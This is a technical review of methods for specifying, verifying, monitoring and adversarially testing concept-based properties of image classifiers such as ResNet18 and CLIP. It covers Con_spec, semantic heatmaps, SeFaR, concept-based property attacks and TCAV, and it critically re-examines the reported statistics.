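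For CLIP, noise in the scope is probably the main reason the predicates fail. They hold on over 95 per cent of the training images, yet fail even in the smallest box around the mean. The solver can combine hundreds of small deviations, all in the unfavourable direction, which is very unlikely to happen in a real photograph. CLIP's zero-shot head does not exclude such points either, because it only requires an embedding to be closer in direction to the caption for "truck" than to those for the other classes. Such an embedding can still be closer to "ears" than to "wheels".

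With ResNet18 it is harder to tell noise from genuine errors, because Mangal and colleagues don't report how many violations come from training photographs that fail the predicate rather than from empty parts of the box. They also don't report how far the solver's counterexamples are from the nearest real embedding.

Independent evidence suggests that the concept scores are unreliable. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class with and without a given concept, on three datasets. CLIP often gave higher scores to the images without the concept, with failure rates of 40 to 50 per cent. If "failure" means ranking such a pair the wrong way round, guessing would fail half the time, so the scores would contain little information about whether the concept is visible once the class is known.

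This problem affects proofs as well as counterexamples. If the "wheels" score mostly reflects whether an image looks like a truck, a proof of "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" is still valid for the scores, but it establishes little about whether the image contains wheels.

### No replication, but a related guarantee

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of these region proofs on another dataset, with a larger head or with a newer encoder. The closest extension is *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original work. It adds a third classifier, VGG19, and a second dataset, the satellite images of EuroSAT, but it explains predictions on individual images and does not prove specifications over regions.

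Canizales and colleagues remove concepts from an image's embedding and check whether the predicted class changes. An "abductive explanation" is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased. With 18 concepts, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of erased and retained concepts, so checking them all would be slow. To avoid this, they assume that the head is monotonic, which means that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They can then test a set by erasing every concept outside it and running the head once. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it, so the guarantee is lost for any image where the assumption fails.

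They also subtract the mean from the image and concept embeddings, because CLIP places images and texts in separate parts of its embedding space. The 2024 results might change with this correction, since it can reverse a strength predicate.

### Certifying a change described in words

Yang and colleagues ask a different question about CLIP: how far can a property of an image change before the predicted class changes? A user describes the change with two captions. In one example, the image shows gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and the target caption is "A photo of triangular gyoza." The method then works as follows:

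1. Scale the embeddings of the image and the captions to length 1.
2. Split the image embedding into a part that lies in the plane of the two caption vectors and a part at right angles to that plane.
3. Rotate the part in the plane towards the target caption and leave the other part unchanged.
4. Find every angle at which another class overtakes the predicted one.

The last step has an exact solution. At a rotation angle φ, the margin between two classes is

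m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the image and the captions. Setting m(φ) to zero for each pair of classes gives all the angles at which the prediction could change. In the gyoza example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77 per cent of the change towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa". With the target "on a plate", it never changes.

An image embedding may not match its description exactly, so Yang and colleagues add a misalignment budget δ. They certify an angle only if the prediction stays the same for every embedding (of length 1) within a distance δ of the rotated one. A sufficient condition is that, for every rival class,

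m(φ) > δ × ‖u − u′‖

where u and u′ are the caption vectors of the predicted class and the rival. Suppose m(φ) = 0.2 cos φ − 0.1 and ‖u − u′‖ = 0.5. Without a budget, the certificate covers angles from 0 up to 60 degrees. With δ = 0.1, the margin has to exceed 0.05, and the certificate stops at about 41 degrees.

The budget δ must be below 1 to certify anything, because all embeddings have length 1 and the margin therefore can't exceed ‖u − u′‖. Yang and colleagues define δ as a limit on the distance between an image embedding and the embedding of a matching text. For CLIP, the cosine between a photograph and its own caption is typically around 0.3, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.2. Taken literally, the definition would therefore rule out every certificate. They acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when images and texts are far apart, and they let the user choose the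 budget because estimating the real misalignment would take further annotation.

To test whether the rotation matches real changes, they fitted reference paths to image sequences that show the change gradually. They then compared the share of each path on which the prediction stays the same. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for some of their real-world sequences. The baseline, ExactLine, blends one image into another in a straight line.

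| Change | ExactLine | Captions only | Captions and a reference image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Cars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

The method usually does better than ExactLine, but not always when it has only captions. The 27-point difference for aircraft seen from different angles is large. The real-world test is also not fully independent, because Yang and colleagues used CLIP itself to help order the images.

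A certificate of this kind covers a one-dimensional path starting from one image, whereas a Con_spec proof covers a 512-dimensional region. The certificate guarantees that the class stays the same, but not which concepts accompany it. However, the method always gives an answer, and it can compare an image with a changed version of itself, which Con_spec cannot express. Both guarantees apply to embeddings that may not belong to any real image. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for safety-critical use.

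### From a sentence to a verifier query

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) translates natural-language requirements, which ordinary verifiers can't process, into verifier queries about one image at a time. One such requirement is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the action ("occlude"). An object detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the beak, and the user can reject the box if it is wrong. A standard verifier then checks whether any permitted change to the pixels in the box alters the prediction.

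Elboher and colleagues tested the translation on photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of credit applicants. The language models identified the object or attribute correctly in 85 to 98 per cent of cases and the action in 95 to 100 per cent. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. The detector's best configuration succeeded in 55 per cent of cases and its worst in 23 per cent. At least one configuration was right in 83 per cent of cases, but someone would have to pick out the right one.

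Elboher and colleagues claim that their framework sacrifices neither soundness nor completeness. This can be true only of the verifier's answer to the query it receives. If the detector marks a wing instead of the beak, the verifier may correctly prove a statement about the wing. The translation also changes the example's meaning, because the query requires only that the prediction stay the same, not that it be correct. The bird classifier, another ResNet18, has an accuracy of 74.58 per cent, so for about a quarter of images the query would test whether a wrong prediction is stable.

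This approach uses concepts only to choose the pixels, so its proofs, unlike Con_spec proofs, involve no concept scores or alignment map. A counterexample is an image that a person can look at. But each result applies to a single photograph, and the verifier must analyze the whole network, starting from the pixels. Elboher and colleagues show a counterexample for one photograph, in which partly covering some purple thorns changes the prediction. They don't report how many queries the verifier could settle or how long it took.

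## What can be learned from specifications without a proof?

A specification can be useful even if nobody can prove it. A program can count how often the specification's predicates hold on test images, monitor them while the classifier runs, or search for an image that violates them. All three start from real images, so they avoid the main weakness of proofs over boxes, which is that most of a box may not correspond to any image.

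### Semantic heatmaps

Hu and colleagues count how often each of the 324 strength predicates holds on RIVAL10's test images, using the alignment map to read the concepts from ResNet18's embeddings. They arrange the results in an 18-by-18 grid, which they call a semantic heatmap. The cell in the row for wheels and the column for ears stands for wheels > ears. Each cell contains 1 (true) or 0 (false) for a single image, or the predicate's satisfaction probability for a group of images.

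A differential heatmap compares two groups by taking the absolute difference between their values in each cell. For example, if wheels > tail holds for 95 per cent of correctly classified trucks and 60 per cent of misclassified ones, the cell contains 0.35. Large values suggest which concepts are involved in the errors.

### Blaming the encoder or the head

Hu and colleagues also use the alignment map to decide which part of ResNet18 caused an error:

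1. Take an image that ResNet18 misclassifies and CLIP classifies correctly.
2. Convert ResNet18's embedding of the image into CLIP's space.
3. Give the converted embedding to CLIP's zero-shot classifier.
4. If the resulting class is wrong, blame the encoder. If it is right, blame the head.

The reasoning is that if CLIP's classifier can recover the right class from the converted embedding, ResNet18's encoder must have supplied enough information and its head failed to use it.

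ResNet18 misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, so the method applies to those. It attributed 61 of the errors (42 per cent) to the encoder and 84 (58 per cent) to the head.

The labels "head error" and "encoder error" imply more than the method can establish. ResNet18's head is linear. The alignment map followed by CLIP's zero-shot classifier is also linear, apart from a division by the embedding's length that doesn't change the predicted class. The method therefore compares two linear heads on the same 512 numbers. A "head error" is an image that ResNet18's head gets wrong and the other head gets right, which doesn't mean that the other head is better overall. An "encoder error" is an image that both heads get wrong, although some other head might get it right.

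To validate the method, Hu and colleagues damaged ResNet18 deliberately by giving random weights to a few neurons, and then checked which part the method blamed:

| Damaged part | Errors blamed on encoder | Errors blamed on head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3, counted as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual block 3, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

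The method passes the first two damage tests, but the test with a damaged head is easy. The verdict on a misclassified image depends only on the encoder, the map and CLIP, so damaging the head adds thousands of misclassified images whose embeddings were fine.

The 101 encoder errors in that test are more informative, because the undamaged network had only 61 and so must have classified at least 40 of these 101 images correctly. The original head could classify those 40 images from their embeddings, so the method was wrong to attribute their errors to the encoder. Forty wrong attributions are few among more than 4,600 images, but many compared with the 61 encoder errors in the original result. The map may be especially unreliable on the difficult images that ResNet18 misclassifies.

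The last two rows come from an attempt to locate a fault more precisely. The fault was in residual block 3, a group of layers in the middle of ResNet18. The usual division of the network puts this block in the encoder, so the method should have attributed most errors to the encoder, but it attributed only 28 per cent to it. When Hu and colleagues moved the dividing line so that the block belonged to the head, the method attributed 90 per cent to the head. They call the result surprising but note that the encoder's share moved in the right direction. This is some evidence that comparing several divisions could help, but a developer who relied on the usual division would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

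The damage may have distorted the embeddings without erasing the information in them. CLIP's classifier still correctly classified 3,064 images that the damaged network got wrong. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they refitted the map after the damage. If they did, the map could have learned to undo the distortion, which ResNet18's head could not do.

### Which concepts went wrong?

For trucks, the method attributed eight errors to the encoder and fourteen to the head. Hu and colleagues compared each group with the correctly classified trucks. The average difference across all 324 predicates was 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. They expected the head errors to differ less, because a heatmap describes the encoder's output, which should look normal if only the head is at fault.

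The difference in group size could explain much of the gap. Random error in a satisfaction probability shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so chance alone would make the differences √(14/8) ≈ 1.3 times as large for the smaller group, compared with the reported ratio of 1.5.

Among the 72 truck predicates, ten differed by 0.25 to 0.45 for the encoder errors, and eight of those ten involve wheels or text. Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet18 is specifically faulty on images with wheels or text. But with eight images, a difference of 0.25 to 0.45 corresponds to about two to four photographs, so the heatmap is better used to decide which photographs to inspect than to diagnose the fault.

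### Concepts under attack

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image to change the network's prediction. Hu and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the change within a limit. When each input value could change by at most 8/255 of its range, ResNet18's accuracy fell to zero. Their analysis attributed 93.27 per cent of the errors to the encoder.

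For trucks, a few predicates, including rectangular > horns and long > ears, kept nearly the same satisfaction probability under attack. Most of the relevant predicates, including wheels > tail and metallic > long-snout, did not. Hu and colleagues use this difference to separate robust from non-robust concepts.

A second version of the attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each number. ResNet18 kept an accuracy of 96.3 per cent under this attack. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but it is weak evidence because they used the same limit, 8/255 (about 0.03), for the length of the whole change. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 8/255, as the first version allows, gives a length of about 12.2, so the second attack was almost 400 times weaker by this measure.

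### Raising an alarm

A monitor can also use heatmaps to detect attacked images. For each class, Hu and colleagues prepare one heatmap from clean, correctly classified images and another from attacked images that the network misclassifies as that class. They set each cell to 1 if its satisfaction probability is at least 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. For each new image, the monitor computes a heatmap and raises an alarm if it is more similar to the attacked heatmap than to the clean one.

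The similarity measure is intersection over union: the number of predicates that are true in both heatmaps, divided by the number that are true in at least one. Suppose there are only three concepts, and the two heatmaps for trucks contain these predicates (an invented example):

- Clean: wheels > ears, metallic > ears.
- Attacked: wheels > ears, wheels > metallic.

For a new image, wheels rank first, ears second and metallic third, so the predicates wheels > ears, wheels > metallic and ears > metallic are true. The image shares one of four predicates with the clean heatmap (0.25) and two of three with the attacked one (0.67), so the monitor raises an alarm.

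Hu and colleagues built the heatmaps from three quarters of the test images and tested the monitor on the rest. Besides PGD, they used FGSM, which takes a single step, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

| Attack | Attacked images detected | Clean images without an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, limit on each number | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
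| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD, limit on overall length | 9.7% | 91.7% |

The last attack changes so little that there is hardly anything to detect. For the first three attacks, the two columns average about 80 per cent, which matches the detection accuracy that Hu and colleagues claim.

That average makes the monitor look more useful than it would be in practice, where attacks are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have been attacked with PGD. The monitor would detect 68 of them but also raise about 2,060 false alarms, so only 3 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. The test also favours the monitor, since its heatmaps came from the same attacks it then had to detect.

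### A total that does not add up

The monitor has a reported overall detection rate of 16.3 per cent and raises no alarm for 95.1 per cent of correct classifications. These results don't support Hu and colleagues' claim that its accuracy is also about 80 per cent for ordinary misclassifications.

The overall figures of 16.3 per cent for detection and 95.1 per cent for correct classifications can't be totals of the class results printed above them. The detection rate is at least 50 per cent for every class. For correct classifications, only birds exceed 95.1 per cent, and the rate is only 7.7 per cent for equines and 42.7 per cent for ships. The simple averages over the ten classes are 73.8 and 72.2 per cent respectively. The columns for attacks don't have this problem.

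Hu and colleagues attribute the low overall detection rate to the small number of misclassified images available for building the heatmaps. A shortage of data could make the monitor worse, but it can't make the overall rate lower than the rate for every class. It does make the class rates unreliable. A quarter of 163 errors is about 41 images, or four per class, so a detection rate of 80 per cent for trucks may mean four out of five.

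The monitor performs poorly whichever figures are used. With the class averages, it would detect about 30 of the 41 errors and raise about 336 false alarms, or eleven per detected error. With the printed totals, it would detect about seven errors and raise about 59 false alarms, or nine per detected error.

Comparing ResNet18's answer with CLIP's would work much better. CLIP correctly classifies 145 of the 163 images that ResNet18 gets wrong, so disagreement between the two networks would expose at least 89 per cent of these errors. CLIP's accuracy implies only about 42 false alarms in the whole test set. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this option but consider CLIP too slow for use during operation, whereas the heatmap monitor needs only the alignment map.

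The map also allows a simpler monitor, which gives the converted embedding to CLIP's zero-shot classifier and raises an alarm if the class differs from ResNet18's. By definition, this would detect all 84 head errors, which are already 52 per cent of the total. The test with the damaged head suggests that false alarms would affect only a few per cent of correctly classified images. Any heatmap monitor should have to beat this baseline.

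### Requirements that unfold over time

Some requirements concern a sequence of images. Mavridou and colleagues, at NASA's Ames Research Center, propose a monitor for these as part of a toolset called SemaLens. In their example, a rover that is following a path must keep moving until it reaches a traffic cone. In simplified form:

always (on_path implies eventually cone_encounter)

"Always" and "eventually" belong to temporal logic, which adds statements about time to "not", "and" and "or". The monitor uses CLIP to compare each image with captions for on_path and cone_encounter. A predicate is true if the similarity is above 0.4.

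A threshold, which Con_spec lacks, would let the monitor report that a cone is present, but it has to be right for each caption. The plain cosine similarity between a photograph and its own caption is typically around 0.3, so a threshold of 0.4 would make most predicates false most of the time. The similarity in the example is presumably on another scale.

The monitor turns the formula into a finite-state machine with two states, "nothing outstanding" and "waiting for a cone". An image with on_path but no cone puts the machine into the waiting state, and an image with a cone takes it out again. If the machine is still in the waiting state when a recording ends, the rover has violated the requirement.

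During operation this is less helpful, because the cone could still appear in the next image. The monitor can report that the requirement has not been met yet, but it can never report that the rover has failed. A useful alarm would need a deadline, such as requiring a cone to appear within 200 images. Mavridou and colleagues present SemaLens as a research idea, with a worked example but no measurements of how often the monitor is right.

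### Editing the picture

A tester can create unusual images instead of waiting for them to turn up. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts from images on which a network meets a requirement and edits features that shouldn't matter. One requirement for a driving network is that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. That vehicle's colour is irrelevant, so the tool changes it and checks whether the network still meets the requirement.

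The tool, SeFaR, works in rounds:

1. A person lists irrelevant features in a tree, from general ("vehicle in front") to specific ("colour", then "blue").
2. An image generator changes one feature and leaves the rest of the scene alone.
3. The network processes the edited images, and SeFaR keeps those that violate the requirement.
4. A VLM describes how each of these differs from its original, and SeFaR groups similar descriptions.
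5. The most common differences become the features to edit in the next round.

The fourth step can find features that nobody listed. For example, teal was not in the original tree but turned up among the colours that led to failures.

Mozumder and colleagues tested one network that controls a simulated car, one that detects obstacles for a rover and one that finds rocks in photographs of Mars. The driving network violated the requirement in 39.7 per cent of tests when the vehicle in front became green, compared with 11.3 per cent for blue vehicles and 10.5 per cent for trucks. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5 per cent of tests, fewer than green vehicles in general, so the effects of the two features don't simply add up. In the Mars tests, dust storms caused failures in 2.4 per cent of cases, and strong winds and sun glare caused none.

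Such a test is valid only if the edited image still meets the requirement's precondition. For example, if the edit removes the vehicle in front, the car is free to accelerate. Automatic checks found the precondition intact in 93.4 per cent of the images on average, so invalid images can't explain the worst results. One requirement is that the car must accelerate at a green light with no vehicle close ahead. After edits to the whole background, 84.3 per cent of the images still passed the check, but the network met the requirement on only 36.3 per cent.

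Changing the whole background may also make a simulated scene look unlike anything in the network's training data. A resulting violation would still be a failure, but not one caused by a particular feature. Edits to single features, such as lighting, caused far fewer violations and are easier to interpret.

Of the reported tests, 16.3 per cent revealed a violation (the heatmap monitor's figure is the same by coincidence). This overstates how often irrelevant features matter, because Mozumder and colleagues left out several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round found no violations.

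### Attacking a rule instead of a class

Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed a more direct search in their 2025 position paper, which is to change the pixels of an image until the network violates a rule about concepts. They call this a concept-based property attack. They later published a full study with experiments, written with two co-authors.

The concept values come from linear probes, which give the traffic-sign network outputs for "red" and "octagonal" next to its output for "stop sign". All these outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the rule needs fuzzy logic to combine them. In the image experiments, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" the larger, and "not A" is 1 − A. If "A implies B" is read as "not A, or B", the truth value of "red and octagonal implies stop sign" is

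max(1 − min(red, octagonal), stop sign)

For a photograph with red = 0.9, octagonal = 0.8 and stop sign = 0.95, the rule's value is max(0.2, 0.95) = 0.95, so the network satisfies the rule. If an attack lowers "stop sign" to 0.1, the value falls to max(0.2, 0.1) = 0.2. Lowering "stop sign" further would not reduce the value, because the 0.2 comes from "octagonal". To reduce it, the attack has to raise "octagonal" while keeping "stop sign" below 0.2.

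Any gradient-based attack, such as PGD, can search for inputs that violate a rule by minimising the rule's truth value instead of the score for the correct class.

Ordinary attacks are a special case in which the left side of the rule is always true. "True implies stop sign" is equivalent to "stop sign", so violating it means making the network miss the stop sign. Forcing a particular wrong answer, such as "give way", means violating "true implies not give way".

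Adding concepts to the left side of a rule reduces the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. An output violates "red and octagonal implies stop sign" only if the network misses the stop sign while still detecting red and an octagon. Dankworth and Schwalbe call this a reduced search space, which is misleading because the attack still searches the same set of images around the photograph. Fewer of those images are acceptable results, which could make the search harder.

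The same method works for rules with the class on the left, such as "stop sign implies octagonal".

### What can be wrong when a rule fails

A violation means that the concept outputs and the class output disagree, but either could be wrong. In the position paper, Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic that connects them, because probes are noisy. If they are right, many violations will show only that an attack can make a probe give the wrong output.

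In the full study, Dankworth and Schwalbe tried to train probes that don't rely on shortcuts. The only octagonal sign in real traffic says "STOP", so a probe trained on real signs could detect octagons by recognizing the word. To prevent this, they generated 7,227 artificial signs that mix shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected (1 is perfect). The octagon probes scored at least 0.988 for all five network types, and the probes for "red" did even better. Symbols were much harder to detect, and scores for the word "STOP" ranged from 0.90 for VGG-16, a convolutional network, down to 0.20 for a vision transformer. The study's rule for stop signs requires an octagon, red and the word "STOP", so an apparent violation by the transformer may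 often be due to a probe error.

The rules can be wrong as well. Under one rule, a sign is "no entry" if and only if it is a white circle with a red border. Under another, a 30 km/h sign is a white circle with a red border and the symbol "30". Every such 30 km/h sign violates the first rule, even if the network classifies it correctly and all the probes are right.

### Retraining on the violations

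Adversarial training repairs a network by retraining it on attacked images with their correct labels. Dankworth and Schwalbe retrained networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using either standard PGD or the attack on rules. They used handwritten digits, German traffic signs and a biased version of the traffic signs, in which every image has a small square on the left in a colour unique to its class. A network trained on the biased version can classify images by the colour of the square instead of by the sign.

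On the original traffic signs, both kinds of retraining improved all five networks, and their F1 scores differed by at most 0.02. On the digits, the results were also similar except for VGG-16, where several rule-based retraining runs failed to converge.

The table gives F1 scores for networks trained on the biased signs and tested on the original ones, and then for networks trained on the original signs and tested on images attacked with PGD:

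| Network | Biased, no retraining | Biased, standard | Biased, rule-based | Attacked, standard | Attacked, rule-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.689 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.938 |

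Dankworth and Schwalbe emphasise that rule-based retraining removes the bias better. The advantage appears in the averages but is small. For ResNet-8, the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap is clearly larger only for the vision transformer.

Standard retraining achieves nearly all of the improvement, and so does the control, which retrains on images attacked to make the rules hold better. This suggests that the rules contribute little and that most of the improvement comes from something all three methods share. That might be the clean half of the training data. If those images lack the coloured squares, they would teach the network to read the signs without any attack. Retraining a network on clean images alone would settle the question, but the study doesn't include this test.

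Standard retraining remains better against PGD, by 0.18 for the vision transformer and 0.15 for M3, partly because it trained on the same attack. Rule-based retraining had no similar advantage when the attack targeted the rules. Under that attack, the vision transformer satisfied 65.3 per cent of the rules after standard retraining and 56.3 per cent after rule-based retraining. The other four networks did about equally well with either method.

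### Rules for program code

Dankworth and Schwalbe also applied the method to code. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, to decide whether a C function is vulnerable, and attached probes for five concepts. Their rule was that the model should answer "vulnerable" if the function contains an unsafe memory operation together with a risky size computation, a missing bounds check, an unchecked return value or an unchecked allocation.

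The attacks rewrote the code without changing what it does, for instance by renaming functions or adding comments. The standard attack kept rewrites that changed the model's answer, and the rule-based attack kept those that changed whether the rule held. Dankworth and Schwalbe then retrained the model on equally large samples of rewrites from each attack.

The F1 score was 0.569 before retraining, 0.423 after standard retraining and 0.587 after rule-based retraining. The improvement of 0.018 is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.04. It is clearer that standard retraining lowered the score on average and rule-based retraining did not. The retraining used no clean examples, unlike in the image experiments, which may have made the standard version more fragile.

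Code has an advantage for this kind of test because a parser can determine from the program text whether a function contains, say, a bounds check. Researchers can therefore tell whether a violation comes from a faulty probe or from the model's answer without asking a person to judge.

### High compliance with a shortcut

Dankworth and Schwalbe found that a network can satisfy most rules while relying on a shortcut. They therefore decided against using rule compliance, the share of rules that a network satisfies across all test images, as their main measure.

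The vision transformer is the clearest case. After normal training, it had an F1 score of 0.917 and complied with 82.7 per cent of the rules. After training on the biased signs, its F1 score on the original signs was 0.132, but it complied with more of the rules (86.9 per cent). The network that had learned to recognise coloured squares would therefore look better if judged by rule compliance alone.

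A rule can be vacuously true. If a probe never detects the word "STOP", then "octagonal and red and STOP implies stop sign" is true for every image. During rule-based retraining of VGG-16 on the original signs, the probes stayed fixed while the network changed, and their average F1 score for symbols fell from 0.653 to 0.015. Compliance rose from 91.0 to 95.6 per cent even though the probes had almost stopped detecting the symbols that the rules mention.

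Dankworth and Schwalbe call for new measures of whether a network's reasoning is correct. Until they exist, counting how often each rule's left side is true, the usual check for vacuous truth, would help expose cases like VGG-16.

### Comparing a rate, an alarm and a violation

Suppose a classifier labels 500 test photographs "truck", and wheels > ears holds for all of them. If the true rate of violations were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is below 5 per cent when p exceeds 0.6 per cent. We can therefore be fairly confident that violations affect fewer than 6 in 1,000 new photographs labelled "truck", if they come from the same source as the test photographs.

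An attack might still find a violation close to each of those 500 photographs. ResNet18 shows the same contrast in ordinary classification, where its accuracy is 96.73 per cent on the test images but zero after the stronger PGD attack. Both figures are correct, since the first describes typical images and the second the worst image within a small distance of each.

A single violation on an altered image refutes a specification if its scope includes that image, but not if the scope contains only unaltered photographs. One violation doesn't show how often violations occur, so it can't replace the test on 500 photographs.

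An alarm concerns one new image, usually before anyone knows the correct class. If errors are rare, even a monitor with good detection rates will mostly raise false alarms, so its usefulness depends on how each alarm is handled. Ten false alarms for each real error may be acceptable if a person can easily check each flagged image, but probably not if each alarm stops a vehicle.

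## How do these specifications relate to TCAV?

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is an older method for describing a trained classifier in terms of concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to measure how a class score depends on a concept, for instance whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. Both TCAV and Con_spec with an alignment map treat a concept as a direction in the classifier's own activation space, but they use the direction for different purposes, and their results can disagree.

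### From example images to a TCAV score

The method has six steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that a chosen layer outputs.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept images from those of the random images.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This vector, v, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
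5. For each image labelled "zebra", compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves along v.
6. Compute the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

The rate in step 5 is a directional derivative. If w is the activation of an image, then

S = (gradient of the class score at w) · v

Suppose the layer has two neurons, the zebra score is w₁ × w₂ and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (w₂, w₁), so it differs from image to image:

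| Activation | Gradient | S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8 |
| (1, −2) | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Step 3 produces a vector even if the "concept" images are chosen at random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They discard concepts that fail the test.

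*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* also tests TCAV on networks whose reliance on particular cues could be checked independently. The experiment used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and trained four networks on versions of the collection with different shares of wrong captions. A network that still recognised photographs without captions must have learned to use the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, from two of the networks. They identified the more important cue only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The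 experiment has few classes and an unusually clean cue, but it is direct evidence that a TCAV score can track what a network uses.

### A strength predicate as a relative CAV

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier to separate images of one concept from images of the other, without using random images. This produces a relative CAV, and an activation's position along it indicates which of the two concepts the image is closer to.

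A strength predicate has the same form. Let u₁ and u₂ be the text vectors of two concepts, scaled to length 1. After the length of z cancels, con₁ > con₂ is true when

z · (u₁ − u₂) > 0

Substituting the alignment map z = Mw + d gives a condition on the classifier's own embedding w:

w · n + c > 0, where n = Mᵀ(u₁ − u₂) and c = d · (u₁ − u₂)

Mᵀ is the transpose of M, which is M with its rows and columns swapped. The predicate is true on one side of a flat boundary and false on the other. The region where it is true is called a half-space, and n is its normal, the vector at right angles to the boundary.

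In the earlier example, M had the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), d was (1, 1), and the directions of wheels and ears were (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then u₁ − u₂ = (1, −1), and

n = (1·1 + 0·(−1), 1·1 + 2·(−1)) = (1, −1)

c = 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0

So wheels > ears is true whenever w₁ > w₂. The map leaves the difference vector unchanged here, though it generally won't. The predicate is true for the embedding (2, 1), which agrees with the earlier cosines of 0.8 and 0.6.

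The vector n acts as a relative CAV, with captions in place of example images. Unlike relative CAVs, strength predicates can't contradict each other. Each concept has a single strength in each image, so if wheels outrank metal and metal outranks ears, wheels outrank ears. Relative CAVs come from separately trained classifiers, which could rank wheels above metal, metal above ears and ears above wheels for the same image.

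### What is present and what moves the score

A strength predicate tests which side of the boundary an embedding is on, so its value depends on the constant c. A TCAV score is instead based on how the class score changes as the embedding moves. This change is a derivative, so additive constants don't affect it.

This has a striking consequence when the head is linear, as it is in ResNet18. The score for class k is then

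score(k) = A(k) · w + b(k)

where A(k) is the list of weights for that class. The gradient is A(k) at every embedding, so S = A(k) · v has the same value for every image. If it is positive, the TCAV score is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The images of the class make no difference, and intermediate scores are possible only at earlier layers, where nonlinear layers follow.

In the truck and cat example, the truck score is w₁ and the direction for wheels is (1, 0), so the derivative is 1 everywhere. The TCAV score for wheels is therefore 1 in all three boxes, including the two where "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" fails. The failures come from the constant in the cat score, w₂ − 0.2. Without that constant, the classifier would predict "truck" only where wheels > ears, and the specification would hold everywhere, but the TCAV score would still be 1.

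The opposite disagreement is possible too, since a specification can hold over a region even if the class score doesn't respond to the concept.

A positive derivative doesn't guarantee that the prediction becomes more secure, either. Moving along (1, 2) raises the truck score by 1 and the cat score by 2, so the TCAV score for "truck" is 1, but moving far enough changes the prediction to "cat". One could instead use the derivative of the probability of "truck", which is positive only if the truck score rises faster than the average score over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. With ten classes, the sign of this derivative can vary between images, even if the head is linear.

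With a linear head, the derivative is the same at every embedding, so a TCAV score of 1 proves that moving any embedding any distance along the CAV raises the class score. This guarantee, which TCAV lacks with other heads, holds without restricting embeddings to a box. Con_spec can't express the guarantee, because the guarantee compares an embedding with a changed copy of itself.

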